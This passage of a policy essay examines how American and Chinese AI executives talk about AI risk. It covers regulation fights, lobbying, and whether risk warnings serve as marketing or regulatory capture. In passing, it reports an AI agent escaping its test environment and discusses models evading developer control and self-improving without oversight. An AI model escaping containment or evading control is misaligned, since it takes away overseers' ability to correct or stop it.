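The contract was worth about 2% of Anthropic's annual revenue at the end of 2025, so the company could bear to lose it. The designation was more serious because it gave military suppliers a reason to drop Claude as well. Anthropic gained admirers, and its app rose to the top of Apple's download chart that weekend, but Amodei could hardly have expected that when he refused. A company interested only in sales would probably have signed something like OpenAI's agreement, so the refusal is good evidence that he cared about those two limits.

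If OpenAI's limits really matched Anthropic's, the government was punishing Anthropic for something else. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

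In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. While it stands, a company that keeps some control over how its models behave risks losing federal business, even if a court accepts that officials also disliked its opinions.

### An accord and a leaked bill

By September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both asking for a slower race, which the White House didn't want to hear. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who believed no lab understood alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. OpenAI called for shared standards, including on when development should slow or stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. He acknowledged that Anthropic's earlier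 calls for regulation had brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture.

Trump offered them something milder, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang and Google's Sundar Pichai signed on September 29. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves.*" According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies should monitor their models, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee all of this. The accord creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

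Amodei signed the accord four days after losing in the appeals court, and told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had accused Anthropic of using fear to win favourable rules, presented the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Signing required so little of the executives that it is almost no evidence of what they believe. Zuckerberg also signed, though two years earlier he had called AI deception a theoretical risk.

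Two and a half weeks later, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing privately to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its main terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom developers might pay, would have 72 hours after an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

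Safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's AI bill. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the bill could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. He considers the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and thinks Anthropic put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns.

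Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the company's June proposals into legal language. He wrote that Amodei's ideas about slowing down were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether they could become policy. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) answers that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, and that Anthropic was still offering this one in September. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to revise the bill.

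Anthropic was telling the public that AI development must slow down while congressional offices had a draft from the company that set no limit on the pace of development. Cimino's explanation accounts for that difference fairly well, but not for the draft's high threshold for blocking a model, since Amodei had been warning about catastrophic misuse for years. Because the private request was milder than the public warning, the draft is poor evidence that Anthropic exaggerates danger to get tough rules. It suggests that Anthropic asks for less than its warnings imply when it is writing rules that might bind it.

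### After the elections

On November 3, 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress. The law firm WilmerHale (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) argues that AI decided few races but that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well. Strong legislation became much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature.

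Both companies made new proposals that month. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a federal law that would go well beyond the leaked draft. It would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators who work inside the companies with access like an employee's. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and to pace the most advanced models more generally. Amodei still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, and he wanted America to keep its export controls while it negotiated with China on safety. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

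On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) quotes their statement that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders human control. She also notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

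OpenAI, which in 2025 had used competition as an argument against rules, now argued that shared rules were needed to keep careful companies from falling behind. It could also point to a sacrifice of its own, because it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped its test environment. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman still called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", which would reassure investors and officials worried about China.

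The proposals came just as politicians who wanted AI rules were about to gain power, but OpenAI had called for standards on slowing or stopping before anyone voted. Executives can read polls, so speaking early doesn't rule out strategy. The same months also brought OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and much stronger models, which would have alarmed a sincere executive whoever controlled Congress, so the timing fits strategy and sincerity about equally well. The timing was more revealing in 2025, when OpenAI talked less about danger while its models were improving. A bill with binding limits in the next Congress could be a better test, since companies that supported it would be accepting real restrictions.

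OpenAI has already put itself at a small disadvantage by publishing its scores on perplexity, the yardstick it suggested. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called loss, which is about 1.39 for a perplexity of 4 and 1.10 for a perplexity of 3. Pachocki published the scores in November. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he acknowledged that they gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood.

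Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures, because he thought companies had to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he doubted that loss could serve as a limit by itself. It measures a model after its first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to write code or solve scientific problems, so it misses much of what makes models capable. A company at the limit could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning, and Kaplan expected the limit to push companies to do more of it.

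## What Beijing rewards

OpenAI and Anthropic spent much of 2026 trying to shape laws that Congress had not yet passed. Chinese executives face officials who can already delay a launch, subsidise a data centre or block a sale to a foreign buyer. Those officials also publish plans and speeches about what they want from AI, which executives can use to decide what to say if they hope to please them.

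### How often officials mention AGI

The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) is the fullest account of the AI+ initiative. It covers AI in crop breeding, factories, schools, elder care and disaster relief. One target is more than 90% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2030, which some foreign accounts overstate as AI across 90% of the economy. The document lists opaque models, hallucinations and algorithmic bias among the dangers, and never mentions AGI.

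Premier Li Qiang presents a government work report every March. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) traces AI's growing place in these reports, from a brief mention in 2024 to large models and AI-enabled phones in 2025. In the 2026 report, the State Council encourages "large-scale commercial application of AI in key sectors and fields", supports open-source developers and, for the first time in a work report, promises to improve AI governance. The report doesn't mention AGI either.

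The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, which came out at the same time, does mention it, at the end of a sentence encouraging work on agents, robots and other technologies. Euclera's English translation reads "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". Xinhua, the state news agency, used the more ambitious "artificial general intelligence" in *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). One news item isn't enough to establish what the drafters meant by 通用人工智能, but the agency evidently saw no need to avoid the English term.

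Johanna Costigan, who co-edited DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on the plan, notes that the five-year plan mentions AGI but the one-year work report does not. She infers that officials see AGI as a long-term research goal, and that companies know they can discuss it but shouldn't treat it as China's only route. She thinks the plan comes no closer to AGI than its clause on exploring pathways, but its list of science projects also includes building "a brain-inspired general intelligence system", which is a firmer commitment. That item appears under brain research, far from the passages on AI+, so it fits her view that officials regard AGI as a matter for researchers.

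In the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, one commenter noted that the AGI clause takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document, and concluded that the drafters probably didn't understand what AGI means. The drafters could also have understood the term but doubted that AGI was close.

Foreign analysts often quote Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang as saying China will not "blindly follow trends". He was answering a question about AI at Davos on January 21, 2025, the day Altman announced Stargate at the White House. The official English version, in the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025), is slightly different: China "will not blindly follow others' practices or engage in excessive international competition". Ding compared AI to a car on a motorway, whose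 driver won't feel safe accelerating without knowing the brake works. He said China was developing AI mainly to change its economy, modernise the country and improve people's lives.

Ding's wording leaves room for people who want AGI but not Silicon Valley's version of it. Nine days earlier, Zhu Song-Chun, whose Beijing institute has general AI in its name, told a state-run news outlet that the race was partly a struggle to control the narrative. He wanted China to try several routes instead of copying America's reliance on data and computing power (Yuan, 2025, *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*). Xi Jinping's instructions to the Politburo that April were more practical. *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025) quotes the state television headline, in which China was to "maintain an application-oriented approach".

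Officials have also begun to talk about losing control of AI. In a speech opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, Xi said AI must always remain under human control and called for constantly refining "measures to forestall loss of control" (Xi, 2026). He asked how people should get along with "thinking machines" but did not mention AGI. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati says it contains his first known reference to loss of control specific to AI. She isn't sure that he shares AI safety researchers' worries about misaligned models, because Chinese officials also use "controllable" to mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

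At least one executive had used similar language at an official event before Xi did. At the annual political meetings in March 2026, Qi Xiangdong, who chairs the cybersecurity company Qi-Anxin, warned that AI with "superhuman" abilities could escape human control and make cyberattacks much easier. According to AI Safety in China, he recommended using AI for cyber defence, which is close to what his company sells. A Chinese executive can evidently issue such a warning in an official setting, and may profit from it.

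### What officials control

Companies need the Cyberspace Administration's approval before they release a public chatbot, as Baidu found in 2023, and the five-year plan promises stronger systems for registering algorithms and assessing their security. Alvin Wang Graylin, a contributor to Asia Society's report from the Shanghai conference, found that regulators still care most about whether AI's output follows state content rules and avoids politically sensitive subjects. He also found that leading laboratories generally treat safety as compliance rather than as a research priority of their own. An executive therefore has good reason to say that a product is controllable and has passed its tests.

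Saying that a model might escape its developer's control is riskier. Angela Zhang, a law professor who also contributed to DigiChina's forum on the plan, explains that under what the plan calls "trigger-based regulation", officials leave a new technology alone until it causes a concrete problem, then step in quickly. She warns that the resulting swings can frighten investors and entrepreneurs. A founder who announces a serious danger could set off that intervention, whereas Congress may take years to pass a law after an American executive gives a Senate committee the same warning.

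National research projects offer money and prestige, and using the word AGI can help companies win them. The five-year plan promises to bring more companies' projects into the national programme and to give leading companies more say over their technical methods. ChinaTalk's *Is China racing to develop AGI?* describes a funding round in which the industry ministry made AGI a focus area, alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots, but the projects were small, with data centres of only 1,024 chips. Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong have also announced AGI initiatives, although their detailed plans stress health care, government services and self-driving cars, so an applicant could present a project as AGI and spend the money on uses such as health care. In *Topology of "China AI"*, afraw suggests that Chinese founders often talk about AGI because it brings prestige and government subsidies.

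The most useful claim for a company seeking subsidised computing or government contracts is that it uses Chinese chips. Charles Sun of Yale told DigiChina that the finance ministry has proposed a 20% discount for domestic products when officials compare bids. Suppose a supplier using Chinese chips bids 120 million yuan and a rival using foreign ones bids 100 million. Officials would treat the higher bid as 96 million, and it would win. Some data centres that use Chinese AI chips reportedly have their electricity bills cut by up to half. Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei's and Cambricon's chips before Beijing had finalised the discount, because public-sector customers increasingly expected it. An executive who admitted to depending on Nvidia, as Liang reportedly did to investors, would weaken the company's case for this support.

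Similar language helps with share listings. The 2026 work report promises fast-track listings for companies "developing core technologies in key fields", and Shanghai's guideline for AI developers gives more weight to technology and usage that officials can check than to forecasts of AGI. Graylin reports that Beijing is reluctant to let its leading companies list abroad, so a founder who talks about going public in New York will probably get less help from officials.

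A company that boasts can lose its freedom to operate internationally. Meta's purchase of Manus alarmed Beijing. In early 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information. Asia Society cites July 2026 reports by Reuters and the *Financial Times* that officials were considering limits on foreign access to China's most capable models, including unreleased ones. However, laboratory heads told Graylin that the government had not pressed them to stop publishing their models.

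MiniMax would suffer badly from such limits because more than 70% of its revenue comes from abroad, which is at least 377 million of the 539 million yuan it made in 2025. If its chief executive, Yan Junjie, announced that its next model would be a superintelligence, he would give officials a reason to keep that model in China.

City and provincial governments also have influence. Graylin writes that companies often consider access to local leaders the most valuable help they get. Superiors judge those leaders on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability. A company that promises new factories helps with most of these, while one that predicts mass unemployment threatens at least jobs and social stability. Eddie Wu's argument that AGI will be valuable because wages make up half of the world's GDP would appeal much more to an investor than to a mayor.

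Local officials may also check what companies say. An anonymous engineer at another large Chinese technology company told afraw, second-hand, that DeepSeek needs approval from the Party's propaganda department in Hangzhou for its outside communications. He thought this was mostly because cities compete to keep successful companies, and had little to do with the central government. If he is right, Hangzhou officials are partly responsible for DeepSeek's public silence, but he didn't say that they object to AGI in particular.

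### Founders at official events

On January 20, 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, the reasoning model that made it famous, Liang attended a meeting where Premier Li Qiang sought opinions on the draft work report. According to Geopolitechs, he was the only attendee from a company developing large language models. The Hangzhou government's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng joins premier's roundtable* (2025) reports that he shared his insights into the AI industry but does not specify whether he mentioned AGI.

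The sceptic in ChinaTalk's debate looked for Liang's influence in the final work report and found only AI+, large models, and phones and computers with AI. The sceptic concluded that if Liang had hoped for a push towards AGI, he didn't get one. But nobody has shown that Liang asked for one, and he might not have wanted it, since he had refused outside money to protect his independence.

Yan attended the equivalent meeting on January 19, 2026, ten days after MiniMax's shares began trading. Geopolitechs' *MiniMax Founder Becomes Second AI Entrepreneur to Meet China’s Premier* translates the official summary. The summary merges the remarks of all the speakers, who included an economist, a hospital president and a badminton player, into general comments about the economy, and doesn't mention AI. The premier was also consulting them on the draft five-year plan, whose final version mentions AGI,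 but it is unclear from the summary whether Yan discussed that clause.

The guest lists are more informative than the summaries. Officials invited Liang and Yan, who had both spoken publicly of pursuing AGI, when they could have chosen founders who talked only about applications.

China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* reports that the newspaper's journalist asked Yan at a State Council press briefing on May 28, 2026, when MiniMax would make a profit. The company had lost 1.92 billion yuan in 2025, even excluding accounting changes in the value of its financial liabilities. Yan replied that the main question for companies like his was still "how to accelerate development", and he predicted a major leap forward for Chinese AI that year.

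He did not mention AGI, factories or hospitals in these remarks. He did use the verb "accelerate", which appears often in the five-year plan's promises. The next day MiniMax signed an agreement to prepare for a listing in mainland China. Investors could take his answer as a request for patience about profits, and officials could take it as support for their plan. According to the leaked transcript, Liang had privately given investors much the same message eight days earlier, but he said explicitly that the reason for waiting was AGI.

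At the World AI Conference that July, Samm Sacks, another contributor to DigiChina's forum on Xi's speech, watched officials and academics choose their words carefully on stage. She thought companies would read the speeches as guidance and might benefit from following it. In the exhibition hall across the street, a woman at Moonshot's stand boasted to Sacks that the company's newly released Kimi K3 model was "the next DeepSeek moment".

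Graylin got closer to the companies' leaders. He reports that Chinese laboratories see AGI as one long-term goal among several, almost exactly as Costigan describes the official position. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot had earlier given AGI far more importance. The contrast suggests that leaders adapt what they say to suit official events, but Graylin doesn't name the people he spoke to, and Yang may not have been one of them. The conference also included a session on AGI cooperation, so the organisers didn't object to the term.

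### Jack Ma's fall

Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, is the usual example of what can happen to a Chinese entrepreneur who becomes too prominent. On October 24, 2020, he told a financial conference in Shanghai that Chinese banks had a pawnshop mentality and that regulators were holding back innovation. His payments and lending company, Ant Group, was about to raise more than $34 billion in what would have been the largest share sale in history. Regulators summoned him on November 2, and the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day. Ma disappeared from public view for almost three months. In April 2021 the authorities fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market power.

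Official favour had not protected Ma. ChinaTalk's sceptic recalls that in 2013 Li Keqiang, then premier, invited him to exclusive meetings and praised Alibaba for creating jobs. A founder who has just met a premier may therefore reasonably decide to avoid publicity.

Ma's experience gives founders a good reason to avoid criticising regulators, and perhaps to avoid fame, but a weaker reason to avoid talking about AGI. His offence was to attack the regulators who supervised his business, who were also worried about how Ant lent money. A founder frightened of prominence would also keep quiet about products and customers, but Chinese founders generally discuss both. Ma has since regained some favour, and in February 2025 he and Liang both attended a meeting that Xi held with business leaders.

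Founders seem to avoid some subjects. He Xiaopeng, who runs the electric car company Xpeng, said on a popular podcast that he had visited Mexico to look into building a factory and found that he would have to pay for an electricity connection. afraw reports that someone later cut the passage from the recording. Nobody has explained the cut, but afraw suspects that building factories outside China is a taboo subject for well-known founders. Nobody has reported similar cuts to founders' remarks about AGI.

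### Forbidden or merely unrewarded

Founders might avoid talking about AGI because officials punish it, or because officials fund other things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a founder has a few minutes with a mayor who can grant a subsidy of 100 million yuan. Talking about factories gives the founder a 30% chance of getting it, and talking about AGI a 5% chance, so the expected subsidy is 30 million yuan for factories and 5 million for AGI. The founder will talk about factories, even though the mayor has nothing against AGI.

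The same founder would still talk about AGI to researchers that evening. But if there were a 1% chance that officials would hear of it and ruin the founder's 5-billion-yuan business, the expected loss would be 50 million yuan, which could be enough to keep the founder quiet in front of both audiences. So if AGI talk is dangerous, we would expect founders to avoid it wherever officials might hear of it, and if it is only unrewarded, mainly when they want something from officials.

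Founders' public behavior fits the second possibility much better. Tang and Yang gave their keynotes at AGI-Next in Beijing. Liang had declared his goal in published interviews before he met Li and Xi, and Wu's superintelligence speech caused Alibaba no known trouble. Even the Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, has printed something close to AGI talk. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a laboratory director who had once briefed Xi on AI, wrote there that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI.

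Zhipu has gone furthest in talking about superintelligence, and officials have treated it well. In January 2025 its chief executive, Zhang Peng, helped launch the Bank of China's plan to support AI companies with 1 trillion yuan over five years. According to ChinaTalk, every major ministry had someone at the launch.

These are all successful companies, and officials may give them more freedom than they would give a small start-up. Sun argues that companies follow Beijing's preferences before anyone orders them to, because they could lose a lot by misreading its direction. A private warning would leave no public trace, so outsiders can't rule out that some less prominent founders have learned to keep quiet.

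Some founders may not expect AGI, and they would talk about products whatever officials wanted. The engineer who spoke to afraw could name only Liang as truly committed to AGI in the Chinese industry. He was probably too strict, given how long Tang has worked on the subject.

Chinese executives also have products to promote. MiniMax told China Daily that it had more than a million business and developer customers, five times as many as six months earlier. Graylin found that AI for text earns little in China, so Chinese laboratories increasingly depend on foreign customers, who have no reason to care about Beijing's slogans. That explains why executives talk about their products, but not why they would say less about AGI, since OpenAI and Anthropic sell far more and talk about it often.

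Official preferences probably matter more for what executives say about danger. Before July 2026, a founder who warned about losing control of AI could not cite a speech by Xi on the subject, and risked inviting new rules. Tang had already taken that risk by talking about how to control superintelligence.

If executives take their cues from Xi, more of them should now discuss control. Tang's recent comments on self-improving AI fit that prediction, though he would probably have made them anyway. The Chinese experts who rejected a slowdown in December asked for both innovation and safety, much as Xi had in Shanghai. But Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, told DigiChina that officials became more concerned about safety as Chinese models approached the frontier. Executives have watched the same models improve, so they could start to sound more like Xi without copying him.

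## Are American risk warnings a business strategy?

A Chinese founder who warns about losing control of AI risks inviting new rules, whereas American executives who do so are suspected by critics of wanting new rules or of profiting from the fear in some other way. Critics charge that warnings of catastrophe advertise how powerful a company's products are, win regulations that burden its rivals, and draw attention away from harm AI is already doing. They often make all three charges at once, although the last two partly conflict, because burdening rivals requires governments to act, while the distraction is meant to keep them from regulating the company's current products.

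### Warnings as advertising

In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on dangers from AI escaping control to extreme concentrations of wealth. Seventeen days later Anthropic raised $30 billion. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* calls the essay "a pitch deck too". It argues that describing a technology as the most consequential in history both warns the public and attracts investors, and that a company presenting itself as the responsible one is also explaining why it should win.

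That summer, Anthropic gave its critics a better example of how risk warnings could serve a business. On June 1 it announced that it had filed confidentially to list its shares, and on June 4 it called for an option to pause AI development. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing". In China, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also remarks on the close timing.

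The proposal appeared in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which is mostly about what Claude can do. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase in May. Claude Mythos Preview made a small training program run about 52 times faster, whereas a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it run four times faster. On one problem in safety research, two people took about a week to close 23% of the gap between a basic result and the best possible one, while a team of Claude agents closed 97%.

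Investors would have liked most of this. But Anthropic also admitted that an eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, and that the agents' research result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

Anthropic did not propose "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced models until near the end. It expected to use the option only if other leading developers did too, and if each could check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic thought this was possible but hard, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. It could have paused alone immediately, but it argued that this would do little except change which company was ahead.

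The post therefore gave readers detailed evidence of Claude's abilities without any immediate loss of sales, as we would expect if it were advertising. But a sincere company might have written much the same post, because readers need evidence of rapid progress before they will take self-improving AI seriously.

A risk warning issued close to a fundraising milestone is weaker evidence of a business strategy than it seems. Suppose a company has six well-spaced milestones in a year, and critics find any warning within 17 days before or after one suspicious. Those six 35-day windows cover 210 days, so 58% of warnings issued on random dates would look suspicious.

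The subject had already come up before June. The previous October, Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who also co-wrote the June post, wrote in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025) that he could see a path to AI systems designing their successors. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) adds that OpenAI described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous in December 2025. Because Anthropic had just filed to sell shares, securities law gave it a reason not to excite investors, though customers and recruits were also reading.

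Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release in April, is a stronger case for the critics. Altman accused Anthropic of using fear to promote the model, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. A warning that a model is too dangerous for the public can help justify a premium price, and Buntz reports that Anthropic charged selected partners five times as much for Mythos as for its Opus model, although it also committed up to $100 million in free usage.

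Anthropic's warning may have been an advertisement, but the danger it described was real. Within weeks, Mythos had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software.

OpenAI doesn't seem to think fear is a good way to sell AI. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quotes an April 2026 memo in which Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told staff that Anthropic's story was "built on fear" and that OpenAI's "positive message will win over time". Anthropic's latest reported annualized revenue was already higher, at $30 billion against OpenAI's $25 billion. But the two companies count sales through partners differently, and demand for Anthropic's coding tools explains its growth better than its essays do.

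### Warnings as a burden on rivals

Critics fear what economists and lawyers call regulatory capture. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a very broad definition of capture, which covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, uses a narrower one, in which an industry makes regulation serve private welfare ahead of public welfare. If a company persuaded officials to adopt a good rule, that would count as capture under the broad definition but not the narrow one.

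*Law Proofing the Future* argues that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture because the technology changes quickly, a few companies control most of the resources, and officials know less than the companies do. Officials who recognise this ask the companies for advice, including on how dangerous the technology is.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in 1983 why a company might want rules that it will have to obey. It can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure raises its rivals' costs enough to let it charge more or take their customers. Fixed costs are a good way to do this because a company that sells less has fewer sales to spread them over.

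To use invented numbers, a rule costs every AI developer $20 million a year in tests and paperwork. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, that is 0.2% of revenue. A small rival with revenue of $100 million and a profit of $10 million would start losing $10 million a year, so it closes. Half of its customers, worth $50 million, move to the large company, which keeps 30% of the extra revenue, or $15 million. That doesn't cover the $20 million, so the large company would still be better off without the rule. But if three such rivals close, the rule pays:

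| Effect on the large company, per year | Rule applies to everyone | Rule exempts companies with revenue under $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of complying | −$20 million | −$20 million |
| Profit from the three rivals' former customers | $45 million | 0 |
| Total | $25 million | −$20 million |

Companies that want such a rule need a better argument for it than their own profits. Also in 1983, Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described how they find one, using bans on Sunday alcohol sales as his example. Baptists supported the bans for moral reasons, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained a day without legal competition. Politicians could please both groups by supporting the bans and citing only the Baptists' moral reasons.

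People who fear an AI catastrophe resemble the Baptists in Yandle's theory, and large developers may resemble the bootleggers. The theory suggests looking at the details of a law, because bootleggers would want legal shops to close on Sundays but wouldn't want more police looking for illegal ones. It doesn't imply that the Baptists were wrong about alcohol or that they got their arguments from the bootleggers.

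In an October 2023 interview quoted by SiliconANGLE (2023), Andrew Ng, who helped to found Google Brain and once taught Altman at Stanford, accused some large companies of "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they wanted to be rid of open-source competitors. Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency a few months earlier. Ng supported thoughtful regulation, but thought that requiring licences would crush innovation. Business Insider also quotes him calling the fear "a weapon for lobbyists".

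At about the same time, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. He feared that a few companies would end up controlling AI. Meta gave its models away, so government licensing threatened its strategy, but that doesn't make his argument wrong.

Two years later, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, made the same charge against Anthropic. On October 13, 2025, Clark published a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley. In it, he compared people to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom and hopes they are only a pile of clothes, and he called AI "a real and mysterious creature". The next day Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also held the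 company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was harming start-ups.

Sacks has since broadened his complaint. Fortune (2026) reports that in January 2026 he called the pessimistic view of AI a "self-inflicted injury" to the United States. In August he accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that license drivers. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks expected models to wait in long queues for approval while China accepted no such limits.

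A more detailed version appears in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), by Eric Miller, an adviser on technology regulation. Amodei had proposed in June that the government should be able to block advanced models that fail independent safety tests. Miller argues that Anthropic can pay for tests and compliance staff but a ten-person start-up can't, and that limits on open models would push businesses to pay companies like Anthropic for access to theirs.

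Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing". He said that Anthropic agreed with the administration on many things and that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help everyone, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine. A week later, Amodei (2025) pointed out in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that California's SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic had supported that exemption and proposed an early version of it.

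Anthropic's revenue was then running at $7 billion a year, so it had helped to write rules that belong in the second column of the table, not the first. A critic could answer that the exemption protects only companies too small to threaten Anthropic, and that a serious challenger would lose it. But SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish documents and report incidents. Even if compliance cost $5 million a year, that would be only about 1% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold.

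The charge is stronger for open models, which anyone can download and run. A developer can't monitor or withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, so a rule that lets the government stop dangerous models could be much harder on open developers, even if it applied equally to everyone. Amodei told Anthropic's critics in August that he wanted rules which "leave room for open-weights models". Whether his proposals would do so depends on details he hasn't settled.

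Chip export controls fit the theory of raising rivals' costs even better, because they make computing scarcer for DeepSeek and other Chinese developers and cost Anthropic almost nothing. However, Amodei mostly defends them by citing the Chinese Communist Party rather than human extinction, so they are weak evidence of why he warns of extinction.

### What studies of lobbying have found

Neither Sacks nor Ng offered systematic evidence of how AI companies influence policy. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to collect some in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, defining 27 ways in which companies can capture regulation, from lobbying to hiring former officials, and looking for them in 100 news articles. Researchers had gathered 25 of the articles themselves. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around the time of three international AI summits held between late 2023 and early 2025,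 selected from more than 24,000 search results.

The study found 249 instances, and 49 of the articles also contained an argument that served to justify capture. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15 and appeals to competitiveness in 12. The national interest was also a frequent argument. None of the 11 recurring arguments was that AI might cause a catastrophe.

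If companies mainly used fear to capture regulation, that tactic should appear somewhere on that list. But the list of mechanisms given to coders has no entry for exaggerating a danger to win strict rules, although they could describe arguments in their own words. Two people coded each article separately, and before discussing their differences they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. The articles also predate Sacks's quarrel with Anthropic.

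The 17 AI policy experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried mainly that companies would obtain no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen mentioned companies' power to set the agenda. By this account, the usual aim of regulatory capture is fewer rules, which is closer to the charge that risk warnings are a distraction than to the charge that they are meant to burden rivals.

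### Warnings as a distraction

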